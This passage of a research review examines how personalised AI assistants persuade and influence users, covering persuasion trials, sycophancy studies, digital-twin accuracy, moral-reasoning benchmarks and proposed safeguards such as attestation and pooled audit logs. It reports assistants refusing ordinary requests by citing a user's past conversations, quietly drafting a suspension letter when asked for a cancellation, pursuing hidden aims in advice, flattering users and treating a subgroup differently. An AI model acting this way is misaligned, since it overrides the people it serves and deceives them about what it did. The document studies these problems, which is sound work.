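| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

Coached debaters matched the restricted AI, so the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say in the time available. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include one that suits the person, or a long list may simply make the case look strong.

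Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. This makes it somewhat harder to think of persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. If Ruth's assistant made 37 claims about the bypass in a quarter of an hour, she could check every one, but only by breaking off the conversation.

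When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

### What personal data adds

If the volume of facts explains most of the AI's advantage, knowing the person may matter less than many people fear. The UK AI Security Institute and its academic partners had already tested this in a study of what makes chatbots persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reported three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

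The researchers personalised the models in three ways. They told some models how far the person agreed with the position and gave them the person's written explanation. They trained others on past conversations along with those details and nine other facts, such as age, gender and party. In the third method, a separate program used all this information to predict which of several possible replies would persuade that person.

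| What the researchers varied | Extra persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal data, averaged over the three methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's original training (estimated from the trend across models) | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with one simply to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| A program that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, tested on two open models | 2.32 |

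No method of personalisation added more than one point. A conversation moved people by 10.6 points when the model was instructed to use facts, so personal data would add only about 4% to that effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved people. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. On this evidence, a company that wanted to change Ruth's politics would gain more by retraining its model than by reading her email.

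Her email might still be more useful for persuasion than the data in these experiments. A score, a short explanation and nine facts are much less than a personalised assistant stores. Knowing about someone's family may also be of little use in an argument about public policy, but personal data could help a great deal in a conversation with Ruth about whether to go to bed, if the assistant has records showing that worry about her health moves her most. These experiments didn't test that kind of advice.

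Some evidence points to a larger effect. EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion* describes an experiment in which people debated either another person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When GPT-4 had their personal information, people had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards its position than those who debated a human. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half the people who debated a human moved towards their opponent, the odds were 1, and odds of 1.817 correspond to a chance of

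1.817 / (1 + 1.817) ≈ 65%.

Without the personal information, GPT-4 still did better than the human debaters, but by much less. The 81.7% can't be compared directly with the 0.43 points, because the first measures how likely people were to move and the second measures how far they moved. The 81.7% also includes whatever advantage GPT-4 had over humans without personal data. The British experiments compared personalised models with unpersonalised ones across many models and issues, so they are the better guide for political argument.

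An assistant could also use personal data to work out which opinions to agree with. In Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with a chatbot for three to five minutes. The researchers had given each chatbot a random opinion and either an outgoing or a reserved personality. People rated a chatbot that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching their personality did little, and reserved people trusted the reserved chatbot less. An assistant that knows what Ruth thinks about the bypass could agree with her, and she might then be more willing to take its advice on something else. Each person discussed only one topic, so the experiment doesn't show whether trust carries over to others.

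### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

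The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and approach in the first experiment, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but produced the smallest increase in signatures, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

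Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. This matters for personalisation because the figure of 0.43 points measures only opinions. An assistant with a record of the causes Ruth favours can pick one and suggest that she sign now, without having to change her mind.

The fourth of the June 2026 experiments measured donations. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 fundraisers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later and could detect neither effect. People gave away real money, but they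 may be more willing to give away a pound they have just received than their own money.

In these experiments the AI argued openly for its cause. A personalised assistant could influence people in a way that is harder to spot, by appearing to help with a person's own decision while working towards another aim. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) concludes that people are vulnerable to this.

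One experiment gave 233 participants an assistant to consult about a financial or an emotional decision, and some of the assistants had hidden aims. Of these experiments, it is the closest to the case of Ruth's employer, who moves her cut-off to 7.40 while the screen shows the usual message. But the researchers set the scenarios, and people may be more careful with their own savings.

### Following advice they asked for

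People also act on a chatbot's advice because they want it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of GPT-4o with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with it, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks afterwards, and the figure was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

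Some of these people would have done the same anyway. Someone who asks whether to see a doctor about a bad knee has probably half decided to go. People may also say they followed advice when they followed only part of it. So the 75% shows how readily people go along with a chatbot, but not how much it changed what they did.

Despite their compliance, people who discussed their problems with the chatbot had no significant long-term gain in well-being compared with those who had only a casual conversation with it. This is a problem for advocates of guardian assistants, whose case depends on people following the advice and later being better off for it. They can reply that GPT-4o had only 20 minutes to learn about each person, while a guardian assistant would have years. We can't tell from the trial whether the extra knowledge would help.

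### Attention outside the laboratory

Political scientists' usual doubt about such experiments is that researchers pay people to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can persuade, but argues that getting people's attention is harder and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would do little to transform politics.

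Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the captive attention in their petition study may be hard to reproduce on a large scale. People outside a study can also close the window, ask a friend or read opposing arguments.

Simon's point about attention applies much less to a personalised assistant than to a campaign's chatbot. Ruth opens her assistant many times a day, and products such as Daily Brief and dots now start conversations themselves. But she opens it to ask about her father's prescription or the internet bill, and fifteen minutes of unrequested argument about the bypass would make her wary. An assistant is more likely to influence her on the matters she brings to it. Her existing views and the other people in her life remain obstacles to persuasion, however much the assistant knows about her.

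Repetition might overcome some of those obstacles. Suppose that a conversation moves Ruth by b points and that a share r of the shift is left a month later, when she has another. After n monthly conversations, the total shift is

b(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹),

which can never exceed b/(1 − r). In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. With b = 10 and r = 0.4, the limit is just under 17 points, so a lifetime of monthly conversations would achieve less than twice as much as the first one.

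Real shifts in opinion may not fade at such a steady rate. At 40% a month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, yet in the later experiments with debaters, 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If part of each shift is permanent, the total could keep growing. But the tenth conversation on a subject may move Ruth much less than the first, because she has already heard the arguments. Testing either possibility would require a trial in which the same people have many conversations on one subject.

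### Three weeks of agreement

Trials of repeated use have mostly been about advice and companionship, not politics. Li and colleagues, who worry about harms that build up over many replies, each acceptable on its own, point to a three-week study of sycophantic advice, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers divided 1,364 American adults into four groups. One group used no chatbot. People in the other three had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. The researchers chose topics on which affirmation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

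People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, among users of the affirming chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the affirming chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70), although they saw other people just as much. The comparison they were making seems to have changed, because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them.

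These differences are small, and the researchers looked for several others without finding them. The affirming chatbot did not make people feel less understood by others, and it had no detectable effect on their intellectual humility. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another style to say it gave the most useful advice.

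The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so the study tests flattery rather than personalisation. Even so, people felt better understood by it as the weeks went on. People can evidently feel known by a system that retains nothing about them between conversations, so that feeling is a poor test of whether a personalised assistant has understood someone.

Li and colleagues also discuss a four-week trial in which the assigned type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this may be because people who are already struggling turn to a chatbot more often.

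### What five days with a personalised chatbot changed

Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells Gemini, has run a trial that separates the effect of personalisation from that of repeated use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire in the second, and no personal information in the third.

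All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made no difference to how close they felt, but it may have affected what they disclosed. The number of personal details in people's messages grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, although people in that group did not describe their conversations as any more intimate than the others did. If the result holds up, memory could help an assistant collect more personal details without the user noticing.

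People also became more accepting of chatbots in general. After the five days, their ratings of how acceptable it was to seek friendship or care from one had each risen by nearly half a point. Ratings rose by 0.74 points for sharing intimate information and by 0.17 for seeking advice. Among these studies, this comes closest to observing normalisation, though it still falls some way short of what the critics describe. Every group used a chatbot, so nobody knows how much the ratings would have changed among people who only filled in the same survey twice.

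The comparison between the groups is also evidence against the idea that an assistant influences people because it knows them well. Both groups with personalised chatbots ended the study less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than the group with an impersonal one. In a test on the last day, they were no more likely than that group to accept impossible suggestions, although the group whose chatbot had memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones.

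One result looks more like the critics' account. After the first session, the personalised groups were less willing than the third group to take the chatbot's advice, though the gap had narrowed considerably by the end. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the chatbot's knowledge of them intrusive at first and then got used to it. But in the first session the chatbot with memory had no earlier conversation to draw on, and its users were reluctant too. The wording of its instructions may explain their reluctance better than intrusion does.

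The trial did not test the critics' main claim, that accepting one kind of influence makes people accept a stronger one, because it never offered anyone a stronger kind. It also lasted only five days and used assigned topics, so it can't show whether people would stop questioning an assistant they had chosen and used for years.

Longer use may change what people take the assistant to be. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people through 20 daily sessions with chatbots that the researchers had adjusted internally to seek or avoid a relationship with the user. Akbulut and colleagues report that, in this study, access to past chats had no effect on the chatbot's appeal or on people's social and emotional health, but made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool. In Gausen's overview, moderately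 relationship-seeking AI created the strongest attachment, so a company that wants to avoid dependence can't assume that only the most relationship-seeking chatbots are a problem.

### Writing with the assistant

Dependence can also show up in the work people do with an assistant. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 46 people read two articles and wrote an argumentative essay with AI suggestions. The AI based its suggestions on the full articles for some participants and only on the passages they had highlighted for the others.

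The first group highlighted more and read for longer, but they edited the AI's text less and reported less autonomy, less ownership of the essay and less credit for it. Their highlighting had become a way of "feeding the AI" rather than making sense of the articles.

The study covered 46 people and a single essay, so it can't show whether anyone's writing suffers over time. It also tested a narrow form of personalisation, since the AI had no information about people beyond what they had marked. A tool that had learned Ruth's style from years of email might produce text that felt more like her own, whether or not she had done more of the thinking.

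### When the assistant's history overrides a request

An assistant with a long memory can also influence people by holding them to what they used to want. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects 118 public reports of how AI assistants and companions handled users' requests. In some, the assistant used earlier conversations to resist or alter a new request. One user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused to help. Another assistant refused a technical request, citing an unrelated remark about poor sleep. These reports show that this happens, but not how often, because people rarely post about an assistant that did as they asked.

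Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people in which the assistant's picture of the user conflicted with an instruction to cancel something. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they did send asked for the cancellation. When it instead wrote a letter asking for a suspension, people sent letters about as often as usual, and 75% sent the suspension letter.

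Only 11 of the people who sent that letter said at the end that they still wanted to cancel. The assistant changed what these 11 did without changing their minds, an effect that an experiment measuring only opinions would have missed. The others may have decided that a suspension was better, or settled for the letter in front of them.

Miriam could face the same problem in September when she asks for help telling her parents that she has lost her faith. An assistant that still relied on her January request might refuse, and she could then argue with it or write the letter herself. Or it might draft a gentle letter saying that she was going through a period of doubt. She could read every word before sending it, but on a difficult evening she might not notice that it left out her decision to tell them she had lost her faith.

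## How well do models know a person and reason about right and wrong?

An assistant that drafts the wrong letter for Miriam may have outdated information about her, or it may judge badly what she owes her parents. A general inability to reason no longer explains such mistakes, because in 2026 AI models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But a theorem states exactly what has to be proved, and a program can check every step of the proof. When Ruth asks whether to tell her father that his stay in the care home is only for two weeks, her question leaves out much of what matters, and no program can check the answer. A model could be excellent at mathematics and still know too little about her or weigh what it knows badly. Researchers have begun to test for both faults.

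### Predicting one person's answers

The most direct way to test whether a model knows someone is to ask both the same questions. Most of the digital twins that researchers test this way are ordinary language models prompted with a long description of the person, not the specially trained model that Branwen wants.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, and filled in surveys. A later revision of the study gave this material to Claude Opus 5.5 and had it predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The material left out the person's own answers to those questions. Participants retook the survey two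 weeks later to measure how consistent their own answers were.

| How the answer was predicted | Share of the person's answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins scored about two-thirds of the way between the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and people's own consistency. Researchers often report such results by dividing the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency, which here gives 72.8/79.5, or about 92%. That figure overstates how well the twins know people, because always giving the most common answer scores 75% on the same measure without any knowledge of the person.

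Twins that had only a random fifth of the interview (24 minutes' worth) still matched 67.1% of answers. This gives some support to Branwen's plan to learn about users by asking them questions. Interviewees stated the answer outright for about one survey question in ten, and said enough to infer it for about four in ten.

The twins were much worse at predicting what people did with money. In five economic games with real stakes, the twins given the most information about a person were off by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The twins' choices were too close to those that would earn the most, and more information about the person did not correct this. An assistant with the same fault would predict that Neil would stop betting once he understood the odds.

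### Matching an average and knowing a person

A model can describe a population accurately and know nothing about anyone in it. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients want to hear bad news at once and 30 would rather wait. A model that assigns "at once" to 70 of them at random gets the totals exactly right, but its chance of being right about any one patient is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

A model that answers "at once" for everybody is correct for 70 patients, but its answers imply that no patient wants to wait. A doctor couldn't use either model to find out which kind of patient Ruth's father is.

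Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, separate the two abilities by removing the averages before they compare twins with people. If Y is a person's answer, Ŷ is the twin's and T is the version of the question they received, the measure is

ρ = Corr(Y − E[Y | T], Ŷ − E[Ŷ | T]).

ρ is high if the twins predict who will answer above or below the average for that version, and zero if they do not. Wang and colleagues calculated it for 12 experiments, using existing twins that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. In an experiment on framing, a change of wording moved people by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the effect fairly well. But ρ was 0.003, so they gave essentially no information about which people would respond unusually. The median ρ across the experiments was 0.028. In a more favourable test, on how American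 Democrats and Republicans see each other, the best model, GPT-5.4, had an average ρ of 0.222.

The broadest test so far, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), found a similar figure. It ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on people who had already answered more than 500 questions. The average correlation between people and their twins, which mostly ran on GPT-4.1, was 0.20. On a yes-or-no question that divides both people and twins evenly, a correlation of 0.2 means the twin is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The twins were also barely more accurate than models given only 14 demographic facts (0.748 against 0.746, where 1 is a perfect match and random answers score 0.629). The twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes or less education, and for those with political views far from the centre.

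Peng and colleagues' twins resembled a generic model more than the people they were meant to simulate, but Park and colleagues later found the opposite. Their best twins on Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with their person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. A better model may explain part of the difference, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results.

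The kind of question probably matters more. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people had already discussed in their interviews, while many of the 19 studies asked for reactions to something new, such as whether to share a particular article. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) also reports a high correlation, 0.59, for twins of 500 members of a German survey panel, tested on other questions from the same survey. Models seem to be fairly good at filling in a missing opinion from similar ones, and much worse at predicting how someone will react to an unfamiliar situation, such as Ruth's when her father refuses to move.

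People with unusual combinations of views are especially easy to miss. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models generate survey respondents from demographic facts alone. Even after they adjusted the simulated answers to match the real totals for each question, some real people had no close counterpart among the simulated ones. A company could check its model question by question and find that the totals are right, even though none of the simulated people resemble Miriam.

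### What ordinary chats reveal

People in the twin studies spent hours describing themselves, which few users do for an assistant. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a test of personalisation, assumes that people treat chatbots as tools and reveal their tastes and background only in passing, while using them to translate a text or write an email. These details may not be enough to know a person well. *AI and My Values* (2026) asked 20 people if they would know a stranger well after reading all of that person's private messages. Eight said yes, though one of them added that they would miss body language and tone.

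In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B list lasting facts about users from their real chats, then paid people to check the list. Over half of the entries that the checkers doubted were overgeneralisations, such as the conclusion that someone is learning French because they once asked for a translation. Others treated details of a task as facts about the user. For example, the model concluded that one user had five years' experience in marketing from a cover letter for a fictional applicant. If Ruth asks once for a polite way to decline a party invitation, her assistant might note that she dislikes parties and start to decline other invitations.

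Newer models also had trouble judging which facts about a person were relevant to a new request. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 20% to 40% more facts relevant than people did. People thought the personalised reply was no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, although models acting as judges widely preferred the personalised replies. These people were hired annotators, and the users themselves might have noticed benefits that a stranger would not. Some of the errors are easy to fix. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to flag unsupported facts and had the model revise them, the share of facts that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90% in a trial of 250.

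Giving a model more of a person's writing may not help it know them better. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as each person would. Adding more posts did not steadily reduce the errors, and the models often gave moderate scores to people with extreme traits. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were old by 2026, so newer ones may do better.

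### When the person changes

Even an accurate picture of someone goes out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect when a user's preferences have changed, using six months of invented conversations for each of 360 simulated users. During that time, an event in the user's life changes what they want, and they mention the event without stating the new preference. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she prefers direct frameworks. The model must choose which of five replies suits her now, and one of the wrong replies matches her earlier preference.

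Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in results from November 2026, with 52.8% of its answers correct. All 25 chose the outdated reply more often than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. But they were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so change accounts for a small part of the difficulty. The researchers had also made the test harder by keeping only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the conversations.

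Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, scored 28.5% and 63.5% on a separate set of 200 questions when given the full history. Neither did better when given only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence to those conversations that stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively, because the models had failed to infer the change from the conversations alone.

Retrieval, which current assistants rely on heavily, did not solve the problem. A chat about a promotion shares few words with a question about how to explain an idea, so software that searches for similar text misses it. One standard search method found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, below the 22.1% expected from picking at random.

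The right answers in this test are what a generator decided a simulated user would want, and real people may want something else. Some chief executives, for example, still enjoy Socratic discussion. The inferences are reasonable, since people who read the event and the earlier preference chose the intended new preference in 87% of the 60 cases checked. But when the same researchers followed 160 real people for 13 weeks, they found that only 17.5% of planned events were followed by large changes in several related preferences. An assistant that revised its picture of a user after every event would usually be wrong. If Miriam mentions in June that she has stopped going to services, her assistant has good reason to ask whether the January request still stands, rather than assume that it doesn't.

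### Right verdicts and right reasons

An assistant that advises Ruth on what to do about her father needs good moral judgement as well as knowledge of her. The easiest way to test moral judgement is to give a model a set of cases and count how often its verdict agrees with people's, but the score can mislead. If honesty is the right course in 90 of 100 cases, a model that always recommends honesty scores 90%, and it fails in the 10 cases where somebody needs advice.

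In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. UAB, a co-author's university, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision for which people would need evidence of competence. A model that had only been right so far might go wrong in the first case unlike those it was tested on.

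The paper identifies several obstacles to collecting that evidence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes one as the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations, including some that aren't moral, so it is hard to tell which of them produced an answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can also answer from several incompatible moral outlooks, whereas a person usually has one. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, designed to expose a facsimile, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive signs of competence. For Ruth's question, an adversarial test might check that the advice stays the same when the care home's name is changed, but differs depending on whether her father would remember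 the promise.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises most tests for giving the model a scenario with the moral features already picked out, scoring only its verdict, and rarely checking whether it recognises that it needs to know more. But Ruth's message might contain three paragraphs about fees and one clause about her father crying, and the model would have to notice that the clause matters. The paper therefore scores whether a model finds the relevant features, weighs them, gives reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and notices what information is missing.

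*MoReBench* (2025) applies a similar idea on a large scale. Experts wrote and weighted 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 cases, and a second model marks which criteria an answer meets. The strongest models miss many of the criteria, but Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test underrates them. The experts had listed everything a good analysis might include, while the models had written ordinary answers, which leave things out. So Zhu and Lazar had the models write lists of criteria too, and measured how much of the experts' lists these lists covered in 100 cases.

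| Model | Score for its ordinary answers | Share of the experts' criteria in its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' lists also contained many relevant points that the experts had missed. 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote those criteria, the models' original scores rose by an average of 18.4 points. They conclude that models reason about morality much better than the benchmark suggested.

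The last row of the table weakens that conclusion. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, listed nearly as many of the experts' points as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either a small model from 2024 reasons about morality almost as well as a leading one, or listing considerations is easier than the rest of moral reasoning. The models' scores differ much more on ordinary answers, where they have to select and organise the points. Zhu and Lazar distinguish the knowledge shown in a list from the ability to turn it into a sound recommendation.

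*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added morally irrelevant noise to cases and found that eight models then listed a different number of features, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. Yet Shaw and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhu and Lazar cite, found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Both results can be true if models are more consistent in recognising what matters morally than in judging what follows from it.

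Zhu and Lazar also cite Cheung and colleagues (2025), who reported that models show amplified versions of human biases in moral decisions. *OMIT the Action* (2026) studies omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting more harshly than equal harm done by failing to act. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) studies a tendency to favour either "yes" or "no" whatever the question. A model that leaned towards "no" could tell Ruth not to move her father if she asked whether to move him, and not to leave him at home if she asked whether to leave him there. Each answer would come with sensible reasons, and she would probably ask only one of the questions.

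These results don't show that language models can't be morally competent. People have the same biases, and Zhu and Lazar report that Kilov and colleagues found models reasoned at least as well as people under favourable conditions. Most of the scores also come from models that companies have since replaced. But a higher score for a newer model would show competence only if the test could distinguish good reasoning from an imitation of it, and researchers are still working out how to build such a test.

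### Trusted before it is competent

According to Zhu and Lazar, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people can credit a language model with about as much moral expertise as an expert ethicist. Such ratings have some value, because a reader who can follow an argument can often tell whether it is good. But a reader can't tell from the advice alone whether the model would have argued the opposite if the question had been worded differently. *OMIT the Action* cites an early paper whose title states its finding, "ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment."

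Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), who introduced MoReBench on the company Scale's website, think trust in models is growing because they increasingly feel like someone rather than something. Fluency, patience and politeness contribute to that feeling, but a model can have all three without sound judgement. When people discussed their quarrels with a chatbot, they trusted a sycophantic one more than a franker one, so people can trust a chatbot more even when its advice is worse.

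A model's knowledge of its user raises a similar problem, because influencing people takes much less knowledge than guiding them. The persuasion experiments mostly involved strangers, and flattery made people feel understood by a chatbot that remembered nothing about them. Even a weak ability to predict individuals is useful to someone who wants to influence a great many people. Suppose that, of a million users, half respond to worry about their health and half to praise, and that a model guesses which group each user is in with 60% accuracy, the level that a correlation of 0.2 implies. The model's choice of message would suit 600,000 people, compared with 500,000 if messages were chosen at random, and the 400,000 mistakes would do the sender almost no harm.

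For Ruth, 60% is not much better than tossing a coin, and a mistake could mean moving her father somewhere that makes him miserable. The system that sends reminders can also improve quickly, because it gets feedback every evening on whether she put the phone down. But it may take a year to find out whether the move was right for her and her father, and even then nobody will know how he would have done at home.

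## What would make the influence answerable to the user?

A user has some control over an assistant's influence if she can see its objective, correct it, and get rid of the assistant. Many proposed safeguards are meant to give her that control. They are least useful if they fail when somebody changes the objective without telling her. Ruth's employer does this when it moves her 8 p.m. cut-off to 7.40 before a stocktake and leaves the message on her screen unchanged. The test for each safeguard is therefore whether Ruth, or someone acting for her, would find out about the change.

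### Rules the user can read and check

One approach is to let Ruth write the objective herself. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots, calls this customisation and distinguishes it from behaviour that a machine infers. It describes customisation as potentially more transparent, because each change follows from the user's decision. But customisation takes effort, and it disadvantages people who lack time, expertise or confidence. If Ruth wrote "internet off at eight on weekdays", she can see that a cut-off at 7.40 breaks her rule, whereas if the assistant inferred the rule from her habits, she has no text to compare the new time with.

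Researchers have tried one objective that users can edit, the list of values that users pick in the Alexandria browser extension. They didn't test whether people would notice if the extension stopped following their choices.

The rule on Ruth's screen also has to be the one the assistant follows. Her employer could leave it on display and add an instruction that she can't see. Branwen's design in *Guardian Angels* includes a partial remedy called attestation. A chip in the server computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that the server's operator can't copy, and Ruth's phone compares it with the fingerprint of the version she agreed to. If the fingerprint covers the assistant's instructions as well as its program, an added instruction would make the two fingerprints differ.

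Attestation is hard to combine with the rest of Branwen's plan, because a model that updates its weights as it reads has a new fingerprint every day. A developer could fingerprint the original weights and the training program instead. An auditor could then repeat the training from Branwen's log and check that it produces the weights now in use, though this would take about as much computation as the training did. A match would show that nobody had tampered with the system, but it wouldn't show that the system served Ruth to begin with.

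### Logs, and how many people have to share them

A record of what the assistant did is easier to provide. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, required an assistant with a complex task to agree on a scope with its user. The scope sets out which tools the assistant may use, how much it may spend and when it must stop, in a form that software can check. The assistant may not exceed it, even in the user's interest. If Ruth's scope included "no earlier than 8 p.m.", her router could reject a command at 7.40 without anyone having to judge her employer's motives.

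The router should also keep the log, because whoever changes the assistant could also change a log the assistant writes. Current products fall short of this. For example, OpenAI warns that the list of sources beneath a ChatGPT reply may be incomplete.

Changes to a filter are harder to detect than a wrong time. Suppose Ruth receives three job advertisements a week from rival employers, and her assistant normally passes on 30% of them at once. Her employer quietly has this reduced to 20%. With n advertisements in the log before the change and n after it, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of

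√((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / n) = √(0.37 / n).

By the usual rule of thumb, a difference is distinguishable from chance when it is at least twice its standard error. For a drop of 0.1, that requires 148 advertisements before the change and 148 after it. The table extends this invented example to users who pool their logs.

| Whose logs | Whom the change affects | Advertisements needed before and after | Time to collect each set |
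|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's | Ruth | 148 | 49 weeks |
| 1,000 users' combined | All of them | 148 | Less than a day |
| 1,000 users' combined | 2% of them | About 420,000 | 140 weeks |

Ruth would need almost two years to discover alone what a thousand users could discover within days by pooling their logs, which is a good reason to let people give their logs to an independent auditor. But pooling works badly if the assistant changes its behaviour towards only a few people. Models that Williams and colleagues trained did this with the 2% of users who rewarded bad advice. An auditor would be more likely to catch this by creating many kinds of fictional user and comparing how the assistant treats them.

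### Comparisons, breaks and second opinions

Ruth could also ask the same question with memory switched off, so that the assistant has no information about her, and compare the answers. This can expose flattery that comes from personalisation. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* also reports this problem in long conversations. The comparison wouldn't reveal her employer's new instruction if it applied to all staff, because the assistant would follow it with or without memory.

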